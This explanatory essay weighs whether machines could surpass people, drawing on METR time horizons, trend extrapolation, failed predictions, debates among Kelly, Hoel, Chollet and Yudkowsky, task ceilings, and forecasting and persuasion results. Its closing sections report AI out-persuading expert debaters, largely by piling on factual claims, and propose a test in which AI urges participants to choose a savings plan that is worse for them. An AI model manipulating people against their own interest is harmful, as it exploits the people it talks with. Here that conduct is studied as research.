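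*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose that *h* is one hour and *b* is 1. The model then completes half of the one-hour tasks, a third of the two-hour tasks and a ninth of the eight-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs. A horizon of one hour also does not mean that anyone can rely on the model for an hour's work.

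METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

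METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, they have to extend the curve beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate greatly. Testers can tell that the model exceeds the range the tasks can measure, but not by how much.

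### Extrapolating a trend

METR's figures make it tempting to predict what models will do in a few years. According to the January table, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. If someone starts from 16 hours and continues each trend, the forecasts soon separate:

| Time ahead | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| three months | 22 hours | 32 hours |
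| one year | 58 hours | 275 hours |
| two years | 210 hours | 4,700 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the two figures in the last row equal five weeks and more than two years of work. Both rates come from the same table, and the data don't determine which will continue.

Nor do the data show whether growth will continue at all. Compare a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with another that starts in the same way but levels off at 1,000, following the curve

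1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2<sup>−*t*</sup>).

After five years, the first has reached 32 and the second 31. METR's correction changed some of its values by more than that. After ten years, the first is at 1,024 and the second at 506, and after fifteen they are at about 33,000 and 970. Someone with only the first five years of measurements could not tell that one of the two had a ceiling, let alone where it was.

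A slow trend is no better as a basis for a limit. On the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the best-known language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). At that rate, they would have passed 75% around 2080. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public examples, but the main difference was that it worked through a problem at length before answering. Base models without this ability still do badly on ARC-AGI-1, so the old trend may have been a fair guide to their performance, though it was a poor guide to the performance of systems developers could build from them.

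A trend can therefore support a forecast over a period much shorter than the trend itself, as long as whatever drives it stays the same. To turn the forecast into a limit, one also has to rule out every faster method, including untried ones, and a graph of past scores contains no information about those. A trend with known causes is more useful, because one can check whether those causes will last.

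### The record of predictions

Predictions that machines would soon do something have failed, as have predictions that they never would. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, expected that ten researchers could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, no machine could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. Simon and Allen Newell had also forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, but this didn't happen until 1997.

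In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh analysed five cases: the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism of AI, Searle's Chinese room, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, and Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would develop certain drives. They concluded that experts tend to be overconfident, that their judgement about when AI will arrive is poor, and that an explicit model is usually better than an expert's impression. These conclusions apply to both optimists and sceptics, so they give no general reason to favour either side.

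Collections of famous failed predictions are a poor guide to whether the next prediction will fail. People remember Kelvin and Newcomb because they were eminent and wrong, but nobody keeps a list of the many engineers who correctly told inventors that a perpetual motion machine would not work. Suppose experts have declared a hundred things impossible and ten of them later happened. A book about those ten would make every such declaration look foolish, even though the other ninety had not been disproved.

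The wording of predictions also distorts the record of failed predictions. "Machines will never do X" can be refuted on any day but never confirmed. "Machines will do X within twenty years" can be refuted when the twenty years are up, while "machines will do X one day" can never be refuted. A list of refuted predictions will therefore contain many claims that machines will never do something, or will do it by a certain date, whichever side has the better arguments.

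Reports of success have the same fault when companies announce only what worked. A researcher at OpenAI admitted that the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this fault by fixing the problems and the budget in advance and counting the failures as well as the successes. Predictions about AI are rarely counted this way, and even a reliable count would help only if the next claim resembled the earlier ones. It would group Newcomb with the engineers who rejected perpetual motion, although only the engineers had a general principle to rely on.

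## Whether anything stops machines near or above human level

The many failed predictions about what machines would never do don't show that machines will surpass people. Denying that there is a limit near human level also needs an argument. The usual argument starts from the fact that the brain's size and speed depend partly on what a body can carry, feed and give birth to.

### Limits that only brains have

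A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and for most of history people had to hunt or gather that energy. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on AI risk, adds that neurons could not shrink much further without misfiring at random. Nerve signals travel at most about 120 metres a second, more than a million times slower than light in an optical fibre.

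None of this restricts a data centre. Engineers can add chips, electricity and cooling, and the physical limits on computers are far higher. They can also copy a trained program in minutes, whereas every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning. This suggests a short argument:

1. Suppose that a machine matches people at some task.
2. Engineers can give it more computation than any brain has, by making it faster, copying it or enlarging it.
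3. More computation makes it better at the task.
4. Therefore it will surpass people.

Engineers can supply more computation, which is clear even without a theory of intelligence. Whether more computation would produce more ability is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether it is used to run a system faster, run more copies of it or make it larger.

Speed is the advantage over people that requires the least theory of intelligence to explain. If a program works as well as a good lawyer and engineers run it a hundred times as fast, it does in an hour what takes the lawyer two and a half weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a machine a speed superintelligence. But it gains only what the lawyer would gain from having more time. Extra time doesn't help at noughts and crosses, for example, because a careful adult can play it perfectly without it.

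Copies are harder to assess. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks readers to imagine a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed. Suppose that each copy estimates some quantity with a typical error σ, and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of *N* estimates then has a typical error of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

If σ is 10 and the errors are independent, averaging the answers of 100 copies reduces the error to 1. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, 100 copies reduce it only to 7.1, and a million reduce it barely further. Copies of one program are likely to share many mistakes. They could split the work instead of averaging their answers, but only if the problem can be divided.

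Enlarging a network produces a different program. Larger language models have generally performed better than smaller ones, but this is only an observed trend. Ray Kurzweil told the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) that each further level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms. If each level takes ten times as much computation as the last, a millionfold increase adds six levels. Without a theory of intelligence, nobody can say what a machine six levels higher could do.

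The argument makes it unlikely that all abilities stop at human level, since it would be a strange coincidence if the brain size that fits through the human pelvis also set the limit on ability in physics or medicine. But it does not show how far machines could surpass people at any particular task.

### Many abilities and their trade-offs

Kelly doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything. He regards intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities, and points out that a squirrel can remember for years where it put thousands of acorns. He expects machines to surpass people in many of these abilities, but no single machine to surpass them in all, because improving one feature of a design means giving up some of another. He also argues that intelligence must be finite because everything physical is, and asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

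There is plenty of evidence that machines can surpass people at arithmetic, as Kelly's own example of the pocket calculator shows. His question is fair for other abilities, but it gives no reason to think that people are at the limit. Similarly, a reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that the speed of light is an absolute limit but still leaves room for machines much faster than people. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong, "because we know so little about what intelligence is".

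In a 2017 essay now in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned the idea of trade-offs into a general principle, that adapting a system to some problems makes it worse at others. He mentions the no-free-lunch theorems but relies on this looser principle. He imagines a superorganism fitter than every existing species in that species' own surroundings. It would have to tolerate heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could never produce such a creature, even though one can define it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors huge numbers and makes up funny stories.

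Hoel may be right that no mind can be the best at everything, but a machine wouldn't need to be in order to surpass people. A champion decathlete loses to the specialists in most of the ten events and still beats almost everyone else in all ten. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a system that is already as good as its resources allow, and nobody has shown that people are. The essay on organic lunches notes that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, whereas one would expect the opposite if each ability came at the expense of the rest.

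A program can also avoid some trade-offs by switching methods. A system that recognises a chess position can run a chess program, which takes up some storage but doesn't make the system worse at poker. And even if specialists always beat generalists, as Hoel believes, a collection of specialised machines could outdo people at one task after another.

Hoel has since added a note to his essay. He now expects AI to become as general as a human being within his lifetime, and accepts that a single system can do well at several tasks without the kind of switching he had described. He still considers a true superintelligence impossible.

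### Surroundings and culture

Chollet gave a different reason for scepticism in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the idea that an AI slightly more capable than people would design a better one, which would do the same, and so on within a short time. In his view, a brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent, and most human ability is in books, tools and institutions. He pointed out that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. He expected superhuman AI, but as the work of a whole civilisation over centuries.

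Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that all people have brains of nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different brain could do. It would be a mistake to infer that people can't build rockets because even the cleverest chimpanzee never has.

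Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs experience, but not that it always needs a lot. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

A specialised predictor, by contrast, might always give heads a 73% chance. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the specialised predictor is right from the start, but after 73 heads and 27 tails Laplace's rule gives 74/102, or 72.5%, so it loses very little accuracy by being more general. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the rule gives about 8% after a typical hundred tosses, while the specialised predictor still gives 73%.

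His main example of fast learning is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero used none of their games, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human player. Chollet's principle that one mind cannot go far beyond what its culture has stored is therefore false for Go.

Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can simulate the game exactly and play millions of games without any physical experiments. Nobody can simulate a human body that well. Kelly calls the belief that thought alone can solve such problems "thinkism". A cell takes days to respond to a drug however clever the experimenter is, and physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider. Yudkowsky allows for this when he guesses that making AI researchers' brains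 a thousand times faster might speed up their field only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress wherever experience takes a long time to gather, but it does not place a limit at human level. A thousand copies of a program could run a thousand experiments at once and share all the results, which human scientists do much less efficiently.

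### The same arguments about size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and co-authors, gives seven arguments that no machine can be larger than a human. Since cranes and ships exist, any argument against superhuman machine intelligence that applies equally well to size must contain a mistake.

Kelly's first argument can also be applied to size. People differ in height, weight and girth, so size is not a single dimension, and by the same reasoning "larger than a human" is meaningless. Yet a container ship is larger than any person in all three. His question about the limit can be applied to size too, since sizes in the universe may be finite and perhaps people are the maximum. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, hold that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with the help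 of AI. In the same way, a ship with a passenger is always larger than the ship alone, however large the ship is.

The parody also counts against one step in Chollet's essay. Children need food to grow, but that does not mean a crane does. Similarly, a machine may not need a human upbringing.

It does not work against arguments that identify a specific obstacle. The geometry that Newcomb applied to wings also applies to bones, and it limits the size of land animals. Kelly's point about slow experiments identifies a specific obstacle too. Hoel's principle would do so if he could say which abilities compete, for what resource and at what rate.

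The parody also doesn't show that machines will surpass people. It is funny because everyone has seen large machines and people agree on how to measure size, but they disagree on how to measure intelligence.

### Task ceilings

Some tasks have a limit that applies to every agent. This limit, the task ceiling, is the best score possible given the randomness in the task and the information available.

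Forecasting provides a clear example. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they state and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*q*<sup>2</sup> = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

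The last term is zero if she states the true chance, and she can't change the rest. For events with a true chance of 80%, the best possible expected score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Someone who says 70% every time expects 0.17, so no forecaster could improve on that by more than 0.01. Someone who is always certain that the event will happen expects 0.20.

The "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose that new information divides these events into two groups. Two thirds of them turn out to have a chance of 95% and one third a chance of 50%, which still averages 80%. A forecaster with this information expects

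(2/3)(0.95 × 0.05) + (1/3)(0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.115,

which beats the supposed best of 0.16. So a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time may still be far from the best score possible. She may simply have missed the information that separates the groups.

Chaos makes some information practically impossible to obtain, because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, an error one thirty-second of the size that spoils a forecast would spoil it after ten days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because the error would return to its original size after about ten doublings. In the real atmosphere, better measurements help even less, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. After about ten days, forecasts of a particular day's weather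 are typically no better than the historical average for that place and season. Greater intelligence could improve these forecasts somewhat, but it could not supply measurements that nobody has made.

Chaos limits what we can predict more than what we can achieve. We can predict the average weather in July without knowing the weather on 20 July, and people who cannot forecast a storm can still build a roof that withstands it. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be after ten bounces, so she keeps it where the flippers can control it.

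In *Irreducible Detail*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson extends the idea well beyond chaos. He observes that, according to the best theories in several fields, simple general theories will never predict most details with little effort. An easy way to predict share prices, for example, would be worth so much that few people could have it for long. No general method breaks all codes, so codebreakers have to know a great deal about particular codes. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, and that brains and software are capable mainly because they contain many useful tools, each hard to develop and none fully general.

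If Hanson is right, no single discovery will suddenly put one AI project far ahead of the rest, as he concludes. His claim is about how fast machines improve, not how far they can improve. A company could keep adding tools long after its machines had surpassed people. A reader also pointed out that Hanson's examples differ in kind. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit, but a market changes as traders learn, so the best possible result for one trader depends on what the others know.

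### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor use the idea of a task ceiling to make a testable prediction. They grant that computers far surpass people at chess, where speed matters a great deal, but they think that in many other areas "irreducible error" is high and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

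These tasks almost certainly have ceilings, but whether people are close to them is an empirical question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the prediction of protein structures, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. A long period without progress therefore doesn't prove that people have reached a ceiling. We can infer little about elections from this case, though, because a protein's shape depends largely on its known sequence, while nobody knows how much today's facts determine next year's vote.

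As of the summer of 2026, results in forecasting had not contradicted the prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. People took the first two places in the spring contest, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, two people and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while Preseen's system had fallen to 40th. The article describes the best people and the best systems as too close to separate, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

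A company founder claimed that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting market Kalshi. He did not expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken the easiest profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Even if the story is true, it may show mainly that a program can examine hundreds of bets a week, more than any person has time for.

In persuasion, AI has done much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. The table gives the shift in points, compared with a chat about something unrelated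 to politics:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. This training reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 when each experiment is analysed separately.

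The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to messages of roughly human length and speed, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

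In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

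These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of how persuasive text can be. They do not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interest, and someone who gives 20 pence to charity may be glad they did. The prediction also allows people to work in teams with simple tools, but the experiments disabled copying and pasting. A team that could paste in prepared facts might have closed much of the gap.

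### What would refute the prediction

A single contest will not settle the question about forecasting. Suppose every event has a true chance of 80%, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. In a contest of fifty independent questions, the worse forecaster wins almost one time in five, because she scores better whenever 37 or fewer of the events happen. With 500 questions, she wins less than 1% of the time.

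The prediction would fail if AI systems clearly beat teams of trained forecasters on several hundred geopolitical questions chosen in advance, and then did so again on a new set. The teams would need the same deadline and the simple tools the prediction allows them. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what "meaningfully" means, for instance a Brier score at least 0.02 lower. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should be clear within about two years.

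If AI systems instead level off with the best people, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it would not prove that machines can't do better. People and machines might lack the same information. Researchers could test this by giving the systems new data, such as private opinion polls, and seeing whether their scores improve.

To test the prediction for persuasion, researchers could give participants £20 and a choice of two savings plans, one plainly worse for them. AI systems and trained human teams, who could paste in prepared text, would try to get participants to choose the worse plan, and the researchers would make up any losses afterwards. If the AI systems succeeded far more often than the human teams, and kept doing so with new participants, the prediction would be false. That would be so even if their whole advantage came from speed, because persuasion would then be,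 like chess, a task at which human slowness matters.
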